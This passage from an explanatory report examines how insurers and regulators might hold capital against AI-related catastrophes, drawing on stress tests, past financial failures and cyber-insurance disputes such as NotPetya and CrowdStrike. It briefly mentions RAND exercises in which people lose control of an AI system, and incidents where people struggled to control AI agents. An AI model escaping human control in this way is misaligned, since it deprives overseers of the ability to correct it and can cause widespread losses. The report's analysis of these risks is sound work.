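The ransomware attack is the best guide to how insurers would cope with an AI scenario. Its gross losses were fairly modest, but its net losses were similar to those from the natural disasters, which suggests reinsurers would have paid a smaller share of the cyber claims. The PRA found that insurers estimated cyber losses in considerably different ways and relied heavily on judgement. Several could not get enough detail about which technology their customers depended on. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, also reported weaknesses in the cyber data.

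A serious problem with scenario capital is that people must still agree on severity, even though they can set aside their disagreement about probability. If one insurer estimates that a corrupted coding assistant would cost it $400 million and an almost identical competitor estimates $150 million, the more optimistic company holds less capital and can charge lower prices. A regulator could prevent this by telling both to assume that every exposed customer claims the full sub-limit, provided the insurers know how many customers are exposed.

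The live format tested how quickly firms could estimate their losses, as well as how large those losses would be. The consultancy KPMG (2026), which sells help with such tests, reports that the PRA wanted explanations of early figures before insurers had finished refining them. The work put particular strain on specialists in exposure and reinsurance, who had to interpret contract terms under pressure. Unlike a real crisis, the simulation gave insurers no live market data, and the PRA did not test how policyholders would behave.

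Seers and Tinson (2026) reported in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* that the industry objected to the test's heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029.

### Proposals for an AI data call

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want the US government to run a similar data call for AI catastrophes. Military planners and research organisations already play out AI disasters. RAND, for example, has run exercises in which people lose control of an AI system. These exercises do not systematically estimate the total loss, but insurers employ people whose job is to do that. Insurers and officials would also learn how to think about events that have never happened by repeating the data call every year.

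One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack, perhaps global, with one disaster setting off others, so a data call that covered it might look nothing like the existing one. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the damage might still be familiar, since a cyberattack or biological weapon harms people and property whether or not AI helped create it. They add that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in autumn 2001, and that insurers now sell cover for it across the United States. But terrorism insurance has a government backstop, so its recovery does not show that private insurers could bear an AI catastrophe alone.

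Another worry is that official disaster scenarios would spread panic about AI. The essay argues that underwriting, the work of assessing and pricing risks, would calm these fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems only partly right. If insurers just estimate the loss from a given scenario, as they do for terrorism, they may find that it would cost less than people feared, but they won't learn how likely it is.

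*Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter wrote with other co-authors, does ask underwriters for probabilities. In its model, one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios. Underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision makers combine the results into summary statistics. The groups repeat the process, each using the other's work to improve its own.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with a simple estimate from past losses. For the insurer with three AI scenarios, none of which has happened, that estimate would be an expected annual cost of zero. If underwriters gave each scenario a 1% chance, the expected cost would be $8.3 million. That figure may be badly wrong, but zero is too low if any of the scenarios is possible.

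The mathematical analysis in *Dark Speculation* favours keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, studying several kinds of risk in parallel, and writing scenarios with enough detail about causes to suggest ways of preventing the events. There are also practical reasons to separate the two groups. Writers who had to price their own stories might avoid events that are hard to price, and underwriters who had spent weeks on a vivid story might come to think it more likely than it is.

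An insurer could set capital using the scenarios and cost estimates, without the probabilities. But the underwriters' probabilities protect against far-fetched scenarios, so the insurer would need another way to decide which scenarios to include.

### The Bank of England's work on AI scenarios

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, and accused them of waiting to see what happened. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April, Breeden (2026) rejected that description on the Bank's behalf but agreed that stress tests are valuable because the future of AI is so uncertain. Breeden wrote that the Bank was studying a range of economic outcomes from AI and working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but did not promise a separate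 AI stress test. A group of financial firms and public authorities that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology.

In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described three ways AI could change cyber risk. In the best case, defenders find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, although constant repairs strain firms and make them dependent on a few AI companies. In a middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but a failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many of them at once. In the worst case, attackers quickly gain access to much better AI, unfixed flaws pile up, and attacks disrupt payments and trading across the financial system.

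The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly attackers get hold of it, and how quickly firms adapt. The Bank did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It also did not estimate what each would cost a bank or insurer, so nobody could calculate capital from them as they stand. It warned that AI might change what counts as a "severe but plausible" event. So a list of scenarios that seemed severe enough two years ago may be too mild now.

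As of October 2026, the Bank was also considering AI turmoil as one option for its next test of the whole financial system, but had not decided (Rees, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*). Its current system-wide test, which covers private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a slowdown in AI development.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, let AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. They want to learn whether agents that respond similarly to the same news could make a crisis worse. Few financial firms give agents that much freedom yet. In a survey published in October, 22% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents with conditional autonomy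 and 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

In late November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because of recent incidents in which people had struggled to control AI agents. The Bank plans an exercise in December on how authorities would coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once, according to Business Quarter. The operational stress test planned for 2027 will assess how firms and the wider sector would respond to an AI scenario and restore their services. A bank could do well in that test by restoring payments quickly, whatever its capital.

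None of this work requires a bank or insurer to hold capital against an AI scenario, and no regulator elsewhere appears to do so. The 1-in-200 rule covers an insurer's losses from AI, like its other losses, but only as far as the insurer's models include them. The Bank said the live test of general insurers was mainly about how they manage a crisis. London South East, a financial news site, reported that the PRA does not use its life insurance test to set capital either, unlike the Bank's stress tests of banks. The most direct route to an AI capital requirement in Britain might therefore be to add an AI scenario to the bank tests, since regulators already use those results to set capital.

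### Who writes the list?

An insurer that wrote its own list of scenarios would have a reason to leave out severe ones. Omitting the corrupted coding assistant would cut its required capital from $400 million to $250 million, saving $12 million a year at an 8% cost of capital. It could do this without lying, by deciding that the scenario was not plausible enough. A sceptic about AI risk and a pessimist would also write different lists, so their disagreement about probability would become a disagreement about which scenarios to include.

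A regulator has less reason to favour mild scenarios and can give every insurer the same ones, which makes the results easier to compare. But if the regulator misses something, every insurer will be unprepared for it. Officials may also find it awkward to list disasters that their own government might cause, such as an order to suspend a widely used AI model.

Insurers can also adapt to a published list of scenarios. The example insurer could sell cover to many more of the cloud provider's customers, raising its possible loss there from $180 million to $400 million, without needing extra capital under the maximum rule. It could also avoid customers exposed to the listed events and take on customers exposed to unlisted ones. Changing the scenarios each year, as the Treasury does, makes this harder, but at one scenario a year, a regulator would need 20 years to test 20 kinds of AI disaster.

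A list for AI would also go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling about every four months, it would grow about 250-fold between May 2026 and the start of 2029, when the next British test of general insurers could take place.

The cost of a missing scenario depends on the insurer's contracts. Suppose the example insurer holds $400 million and its list of scenarios omits a weakness in widely used cryptography. If that weakness leads 9,000 customers to claim $100,000 each, the insurer owes $900 million. It is $500 million short, and its customers may not get paid.

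An annual sub-limit for all widespread events would cap the shortfall at $600 million, whatever the list left out. Cutting that sub-limit to $40,000 would remove the shortfall, but customers would have less cover.

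## How have stress tests and limits failed in finance?

Stress tests can fail in ways other than leaving out a scenario. Between 2008 and 2023, existing tests or limits failed to prevent trouble at two housing lenders, an insurer, a group of pension funds and a bank.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders or guarantee them against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, made them hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions in housing and interest rates, plus 30% for management and operational risks. The companies met this requirement for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

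Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. In late 2007, the model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, but the actual rate was about 2%. The actual rate reached 2.5% in 2008, while the prediction barely changed.

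The researchers gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates, so falling prices do not explain this error. The link between borrowing and default had strengthened. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

Re-estimating the model every quarter, with data available at the time, would have roughly halved its errors during the housing bust. Frame and colleagues also tried adding credit scores, loan documentation and local unemployment. They then calculated the losses each version would have projected under OFHEO's scenario and compared those losses with the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of the loans guaranteed.

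| Version of the model | Projected losses first exceed 0.45% | Projected losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's published model | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Updated model with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall 11% from their peak, whereas actual prices fell 18%. With the actual path of prices and the fullest model, the test would have shown a capital shortage in 2006, but nobody knew that path at the time. Frame and colleagues do not blame the test for this, since a scenario harsh enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it was worth.

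Even the improved model would not have shown a problem before 2006, because the test covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Officials had considered including future loans but decided that estimating their number and quality would be too speculative.

### AIG's collateral calls

The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts under which it would pay if certain debts went bad. By the end of 2007 it covered about $78 billion of securities built from mortgages and other loans. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, AIG used a model to conclude with 99.85% confidence that the holders of the debt would never suffer a real loss, even in a recession as bad as any since the Second World War. Around the start of 2006, AIG decided to stop selling this cover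 on subprime mortgages, but it kept its existing contracts.

Those contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the market value of the debt fell or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. For example, if the market price of $10 billion of covered debt fell by 40%, the buyer might demand $4 billion immediately, even if every borrower later repaid. The model estimated eventual defaults but not these demands. Several senior executives told the commission that they learned of the collateral terms only when the demands began in July 2007.

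By 12 September 2008 AIG had handed over about $19 billion on these contracts and was also losing cash through a separate business that lent out its bonds. Three days later the rating agencies downgraded it, which let buyers demand billions more. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) put AIG's gross losses on credit default swaps at more than $60 billion by February 2009.

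AIG could have calculated the maximum for these cash demands from its contracts, just as an insurer can add up its policy limits. The maximum was roughly the $78 billion it had covered, which would have been alarming whatever anyone thought about the chance of mortgage defaults.

### The British pension funds

British pension schemes that promise fixed pensions need assets that rise and fall in value with those promises. Many had invested in liability-driven investment funds, which borrow to hold more long-term government bonds, or gilts, than their own money would buy. When interest rates rise, gilts lose value and the funds must give their lenders more collateral.

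Suppose a fund holds £300 million of gilts, backed by £100 million of its own money, and the gilts' price falls by about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise. If yields rise by one point, the fund loses £60 million, leaving it with £240 million of gilts backed by £40 million of its own money. To restore its original three-to-one ratio, it must sell half of those gilts or persuade its pension schemes to send cash. If yields rise another half point before it can do either, it has only £10 million left.

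In 2018 the Bank of England checked whether pension funds and similar investors could meet the collateral demands from a sudden one-percentage-point rise in yields. On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Over four days, yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than the Bank had tested, and more than twice as much as in any comparable period since 2000. Funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down and triggered further demands for collateral. Bank of England staff later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to this forced selling.

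The Bank stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of gilts. Regulators later told the funds to prepare for a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Most of the pension schemes were not becoming insolvent, because higher interest rates also reduced the value of the pensions they owed. Like AIG, the funds ran short of cash long before anyone could know their final losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank

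When interest rates were very low, Silicon Valley Bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, most of them backed by the US government. From March 2022 to February 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 4.5 percentage points. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, and its total equity was about $16 billion.

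The Federal Reserve's main stress scenarios for 2022 and 2023 would have missed the main weakness of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank held bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but neither scenario had rates rising. The one published in February 2022 had short-term rates staying near zero and long-term rates falling, as they usually do in a deep recession. The one published in February 2023 also had rates falling, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable. The bank did not have to take either test, because it had grown too recently to qualify before 2024.

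The bank also had internal limits on interest-rate risk, which it had exceeded on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's review, led by its governor Michael Barr. In April 2022 the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which reduced the measured risk although it still owned the same bonds.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March, they tried to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. The Basel limit on large exposures could not have prevented this failure because it exempts government debt and, in any case, the bonds had not defaulted.

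### Why banks chose mild tests

Before the 2008 crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA invited banks to describe their stress tests, and found the stresses very modest. Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank, recalled one banker explaining that nobody had a reason to show managers a severe test. In a shock that bad, the banker said, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Haldane thought the crisis had proved the banker right.

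When officials later asked banks to test how they would fare in a severe recession, some replied that a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that banks were using stress tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk, and called this "regulatory camouflage".

Many risk models made the problem worse by relying on data from the calm decade before 2007. In the 25 years to 2007, the British economy's worst annual fall was 1.4%, but over a much longer history the average 1-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs reported market moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If markets followed a normal distribution, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong.

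Small errors in such models can be very expensive for anyone selling insurance. Haldane considered a firm that in June 2007 sold five years of protection against a fall of more than 40% in British shares, at a price based on the calm decade. By early 2009, covering that position would have cost about 60 times what the firm had earned from selling the protection.

### Losses that firms cause by reacting

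*Endogenous Risk* (2002), by Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin, compares financial crises to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. When the bridge began to sway, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance and ended up walking in time with one another, which made it sway more. Engineers who assumed that people walk independently would have expected the bridge to be steady. A stress test that assumes nobody responds to the shock has a similar flaw.

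A simple sum shows how large the error can be. Suppose bad news lowers the price of a bond by d, and every fall forces sales that cause a further fall f times as large. The total fall is

d + fd + f²d + … = d / (1 − f)

If f is 0.5, the price falls twice as far as the news alone would justify, and if f is 0.8, it falls five times as far. By one estimate, forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilts, which implies an f of 0.5 or more. Testing a fund against the news alone would therefore have left out at least half its losses.

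Danielsson and six co-authors had warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that regulation could strengthen this effect. If rules encouraged banks to use similar value-at-risk models, the banks would respond by selling the same assets at the same time, perhaps causing a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Haldane's figures for British banks are consistent with this warning. Allowing for trouble at other banks raised estimates of a bank's value at risk by a median of around 40%.

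Haldane proposed fixing the stress test by running it in rounds. Regulators would work out how the banks' first responses would affect one another, then ask the banks to respond again. In 2026 the ECB found that many banks planned the same rescue measures, which suggests that a single round is still not enough.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. It uses the results to set the stress capital buffer, which is part of each bank's capital requirement. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

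A bank that knows the test in advance can prepare for it. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model projects a 9% loss on a bank's $10 billion of office loans, and the bank replaces them with $10 billion of other loans on which the model projects a 4% loss. Its projected loss falls by $500 million. The bank is safer if the model is right, but if the model underestimates losses on the new loans, the bank may be just as risky as before while holding less capital.

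But banks have reasonable complaints about secrecy. Business groups sued the Federal Reserve in 2024, claiming that its opaque methods broke administrative law (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the tests had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable changes from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A bank that can't predict its capital requirement may find it hard to plan its lending.

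In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for comment. Barr cast the only vote against the proposal and predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the test would become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". Barr expected banks to game the test and the Federal Reserve to make its models more optimistic.

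The board approved the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed, and announced them on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the board will seek comments every year and average results over two years. 鲍, in the Chinese-language news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, writes that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

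Averaging also slows the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected loss jumped from 3% to 7% of its risk-weighted assets, the average in the first year would be only 5%.

OFHEO's experience supports Barr's warning. By law OFHEO had to publish its test in enough detail for anyone to run it, and to invite comments before changing it. Frame and colleagues think this discouraged updates and turned the test into a compliance exercise. It also left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac free to take risks that the model measured badly. Publication didn't lead outsiders to find the flaws in time, either. In 2002 a paper by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors, published by Fannie Mae, concluded that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

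But OFHEO was an unusually weak regulator. It depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies it supervised had great influence in Congress. The Federal Reserve funds itself and writes new scenarios every year, so publication need not freeze its test for long. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) delayed new buffers, keeping the existing ones until 2027 so that it could consider public comments first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that the existing buffers were out of date.

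*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in the most recent test, in June 2026, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform. The banks may have become safer, or the test may have become easier to pass.

One of the new rules should make the tests harder to game. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. The Federal Reserve could go further by keeping one scenario secret until the test begins. Banks would still learn the general rules but could not arrange their loans around every scenario.

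Barr has suggested separating capital requirements from test results so that banks have no reason to game the tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by 鲍, would similarly use stress tests to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would make the tests more like the British reverse stress tests, which do not set capital directly. Regulators would then need another way to set capital requirements.

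### Evidence that stress tests have helped

In February 2009, the month of Haldane's speech, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banks. Barr (2025) describes it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* as an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks. Officials told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that investors had mostly guessed which banks were short of capital, but learned more from the test about how large the shortages were.

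Frame and colleagues point out that the government had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Without that promise, announcing that a bank had failed the test might have started a run on it. The test therefore owed much of its success to that promise.

Barr also credits stress testing with pushing large banks to more than double their equity capital ratios, according to *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. New international capital rules arrived over the same period, so the tests probably caused only part of the increase. The extra capital protects banks even from events that no scenario included, because capital can absorb a loss from any cause.

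The pandemic partly tested the larger buffers. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, compared with a peak of 10% in that year's stress scenario, and no large American bank failed. But the government supported households and businesses with trillions of dollars, which prevented many loans from going bad. The Federal Reserve also bought huge amounts of bonds to keep markets working, and restricted the banks' dividends and share buybacks. The banks were clearly stronger than in 2008, but nobody knows how they would have done without this help.

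### Which failures could happen with AI?

A test for AI losses could go out of date much faster than OFHEO's did, because AI agents are improving quickly. Averaging two annual results, or waiting a year for comments on a new model, would reduce accuracy far more for AI than for mortgage lending.

OFHEO's decision to ignore future business would be especially dangerous for an insurer of AI agents. A mortgage lender has to make new loans to increase its exposure, but an AI insurer's risk can grow under its existing policies as customers give their agents more work. In a January test, the insurer might assume that 500 firms let their agents make payments, when 2,000 will by December. Policy limits would still cap the loss, so the insurer could test what would happen if every customer claimed in full.

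An AI insurer could also repeat AIG's mistake of estimating its final losses without checking when it must pay them. Suppose it owes customers $400 million within a month of an AI failure and expects reinsurers to repay $300 million six months later. It needs $400 million in cash, although its final loss is only $100 million. Some reinsurance contracts let insurers cancel or demand collateral if the reinsurer's credit rating falls, much as AIG's contracts did.

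Runs are less of a concern for cyber insurers than for banks, since a policyholder cannot demand the full policy limit just because it has lost confidence in its insurer. It must first have a covered loss, and proving one takes time. Forced selling also matters less, because selling bonds to pay claims does not make a faulty AI model any worse. But customers could still make an AI failure worse by all reacting the same way. If thousands of firms switched from a failed supplier to the same backup, they might overload it and cause a second outage.

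The authorities would have fewer ways to stop a crisis caused by an AI failure. The Bank of England could rescue the pension funds because they needed someone to buy gilts, and it can create pounds to do so. A central bank could lend to firms hit by an AI failure, but it could not repair a corrupted model or recover their data.

Silicon Valley Bank's internal limits failed partly because the bank could change the model that measured its risk. An insurer's managers would be tempted to do the same if their limit applied to an estimate, such as a 1-in-200 loss from AI. They could not quietly change a dollar limit written into customers' policies, although they could still raise their total exposure by selling more policies.

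## What has cyber insurance shown about shared, hard-to-price losses?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI. When insurers started selling it, they had few past losses to learn from, attackers kept changing their methods, and customers ran much of the same software. Insurers' first very large cyber loss came mainly from policies they had never meant to cover cyberattacks.

### NotPetya and silent cover

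By April 2017 attackers had broken into the systems of the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms use to send tax data to Ukraine's government. They hid a backdoor in the program's updates. Merck, an American drug company, had a server in Ukraine that downloaded these updates automatically. On 27 June the malware now known as NotPetya came through that backdoor. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia.

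Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* puts the economic damage from the NotPetya cyberattack at $10 billion and the insured part at more than $3 billion. Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, reported that about 90% of the insured loss was silent, meaning it fell under policies that didn't expressly cover cyberattacks. Most of the silent loss came from property policies that also cover lost business. Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of Verisk, estimated that Merck accounted for about $2 billion of the insured loss. Only $250 million of Merck's insured loss came from policies that expressly covered cyberattacks.

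PCS had first forecast an insured loss of $275 million for Merck, according to Reuters' *Merck's Cyber Attack Could Cost Insurers $275M*. That is close to its later figure for the cyber policies alone. The insurers could have calculated the most they could owe from their contracts. Merck had property cover of up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays first. PCS's later estimate appears to assume that insurers would pay the full limit, although Merck's lawsuit concerned about $1.4 billion. It was harder to determine whether the property policies covered malware at all.

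Two other victims, the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, suffered large losses and had no cyber insurance, according to Verisk's *PCS Global Risk Loss Report 2017*.

### Was it an act of war?

Merck's policies covered all risks of property damage, including data corruption, except those they specifically excluded. One exclusion was for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay, citing this exclusion. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack.

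The insurers argued that "hostile" included any government action that showed ill will. In May 2023 the appeals court disagreed and held that the exclusion required military action. Courts in New Jersey interpret exclusions narrowly, and the judges found no case in which a court had applied a similar exclusion outside a war or a concerted military operation. The trial judge had said that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but "did nothing to change the language". Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible, because it made no difference under their reading of the exclusion.

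Insurers have long used war exclusions to avoid losses they cannot price. The appeal court quoted an earlier New Jersey ruling that described the purpose of these exclusions as removing liability where it is "impossible to evaluate the risks". An insurer can refuse such a risk without estimating its probability, but only if the policy describes the risk clearly enough for a court to recognise it.

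Many of Merck's insurers had settled by the time of the appeal, leaving $699 million in dispute. The others settled in early 2024, a few days before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case (McGuireWoods, 2024). The food company Mondelez had claimed $100 million from Zurich after losing 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya (The Record, *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*). The two companies settled on the day their trial was expected to end (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). The companies did not disclose the terms of either the Merck or the Mondelez settlement.

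After more than six years, these two disputes had produced one appeal ruling, in one American state, about wording that insurers were already replacing. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) says an English court might well reach a different conclusion.

### Ending the silence

In January 2019 the PRA told insurers to have plans for reducing their unintended cyber exposure. That July, Lloyd's (2019) required every policy in its market either to cover cyber losses expressly or to exclude them. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020, with liability policies and reinsurance to follow in 2020 and 2021. It applied to losses from accidents, such as lost data, as well as from attacks. Customers whose property insurers excluded cyber losses had to buy other cover or bear the losses themselves.

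In countries where the law prevented insurers from changing a policy's wording, Lloyd's told them to assume the policy covered cyber losses when they added up their exposure. An insurer could do the same for AI by counting the full limit of every policy that does not mention AI. The insurer would overstate its likely losses, but it would not have to guess how a court might rule.

The rule did not end silent cover everywhere. Simmons & Simmons report that insurers outside Lloyd's can still leave cyber unmentioned, and that many use war exclusions similar to one written before the Second World War. Even within Lloyd's, the rush to meet the deadlines produced inconsistent wording. If a customer has a silent property policy and a separate cyber policy, both insurers may owe money for the same loss and disagree about how to split the payment.

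### Excluding attacks by governments

Lloyd's issued a second rule in August 2022, effective March 2023. It required insurers selling standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024) sorted the resulting clauses into seven types and set dates for phasing out three of them. The first three types, all still allowed, treat state-backed attacks as follows.

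| State-backed attack | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a war | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cripples a country in peacetime; loss inside that country | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cripples a country in peacetime; loss elsewhere | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| Cripples no country, in peacetime | Excluded | Covered | Covered |

Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025) is a model clause that follows the third pattern. It applies when an attack has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's defence, or on its functioning by disrupting essential services such as banks, hospitals or utilities.

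If Merck's policies had contained this clause in 2017 and the insurers had proved that Russia was behind NotPetya, they would still have owed money for damage to Merck's computers in the United States, unless they could also show that the attack was part of a war. Russia was then backing an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine, so the two sides would probably have argued instead about whether NotPetya was part of it.

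Nobody has yet tested in court how badly an attack must impair a country for the exclusion to apply. Simmons & Simmons ask whether it would still apply if a government quickly restored its security.

Lloyd's acknowledges that criminals and accidents can also cause losses across the whole market. The clauses therefore leave insurers exposed to many shared failures, and they do not set a maximum loss. A sub-limit for any widespread event, like the one in Gen Re's example, sets one no matter who caused it.

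### Proving who was behind an attack

An insurer can use these exclusions only if it can show that a state was responsible. The law firm Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) notes that American intelligence officials have said there is no "simple technical process" for establishing this. Under an earlier model clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), the main test was whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located had blamed another state. Bradley pointed out that this government might have carried out the attack itself.

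The newer clause requires both sides to consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement. Other versions leave out attribution, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. An insurer using one of these versions would still have to prove its case, but without an agreed method.

Delay is another problem. The US and UK governments did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until 2018, and a company whose computers are down needs money much sooner. Simmons & Simmons suggest that an insurer may pay for emergency help at once while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

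An insurer should not count on such an exclusion when deciding how much capital to hold. Suppose an attack produces $900 million in claims, and the insurer believes it has a 60% chance of avoiding them by proving that a state was responsible. Its expected payment is $360 million, but it will owe either nothing or the full $900 million. If it holds only $360 million, it has a 40% chance of being $540 million short.

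*Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) describes a case from March 2026. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. The attackers demanded no ransom. According to S&P Global, the group called the attack a response to the bombing of a school in Iran during the war there. Damage to one manufacturer would probably not cripple a country, but an insurer using the newer clause might argue that the attack was part of the war. The insurer would have to show that Handala acted for the Iranian state rather than merely sympathising with it.

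### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, and millions of Windows computers crashed. The outage led airlines to cancel or delay more than 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024). Insurers had feared this kind of accumulation of losses, although the cause was not an attack.

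Insurers paid for little of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that cyber policies would cover at most 10% to 20% of the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Digital Watch's *Financial Times* repeats an estimate that the total damage was about $15 billion.

| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | Share insured |
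|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 (Verisk) | $4 billion | $50–60 million | 1% to 2% |
| NotPetya, 2017 (Verisk) | $10 billion | Over $3 billion | About 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024, Fortune 500 only (Parametrix) | $5.4 billion | $0.54–1.08 billion | 10% to 20% |

Several features of the contracts kept the insured loss small. Cyber policies usually pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted 4 to 12 hours, and CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, so many firms recovered before their cover began. Large companies also had large deductibles, and their limits were low compared with what an outage could cost. Insurers often sell cover for accidental outages as an extra with its own sub-limit, and some companies did not have it.

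The outage was also much less harmful than a serious attack. Nobody had stolen or encrypted any data, so customers needed to spend little on investigators, lawyers or restoring files, and they had no ransom to pay. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of the world's companies with cyber insurance.

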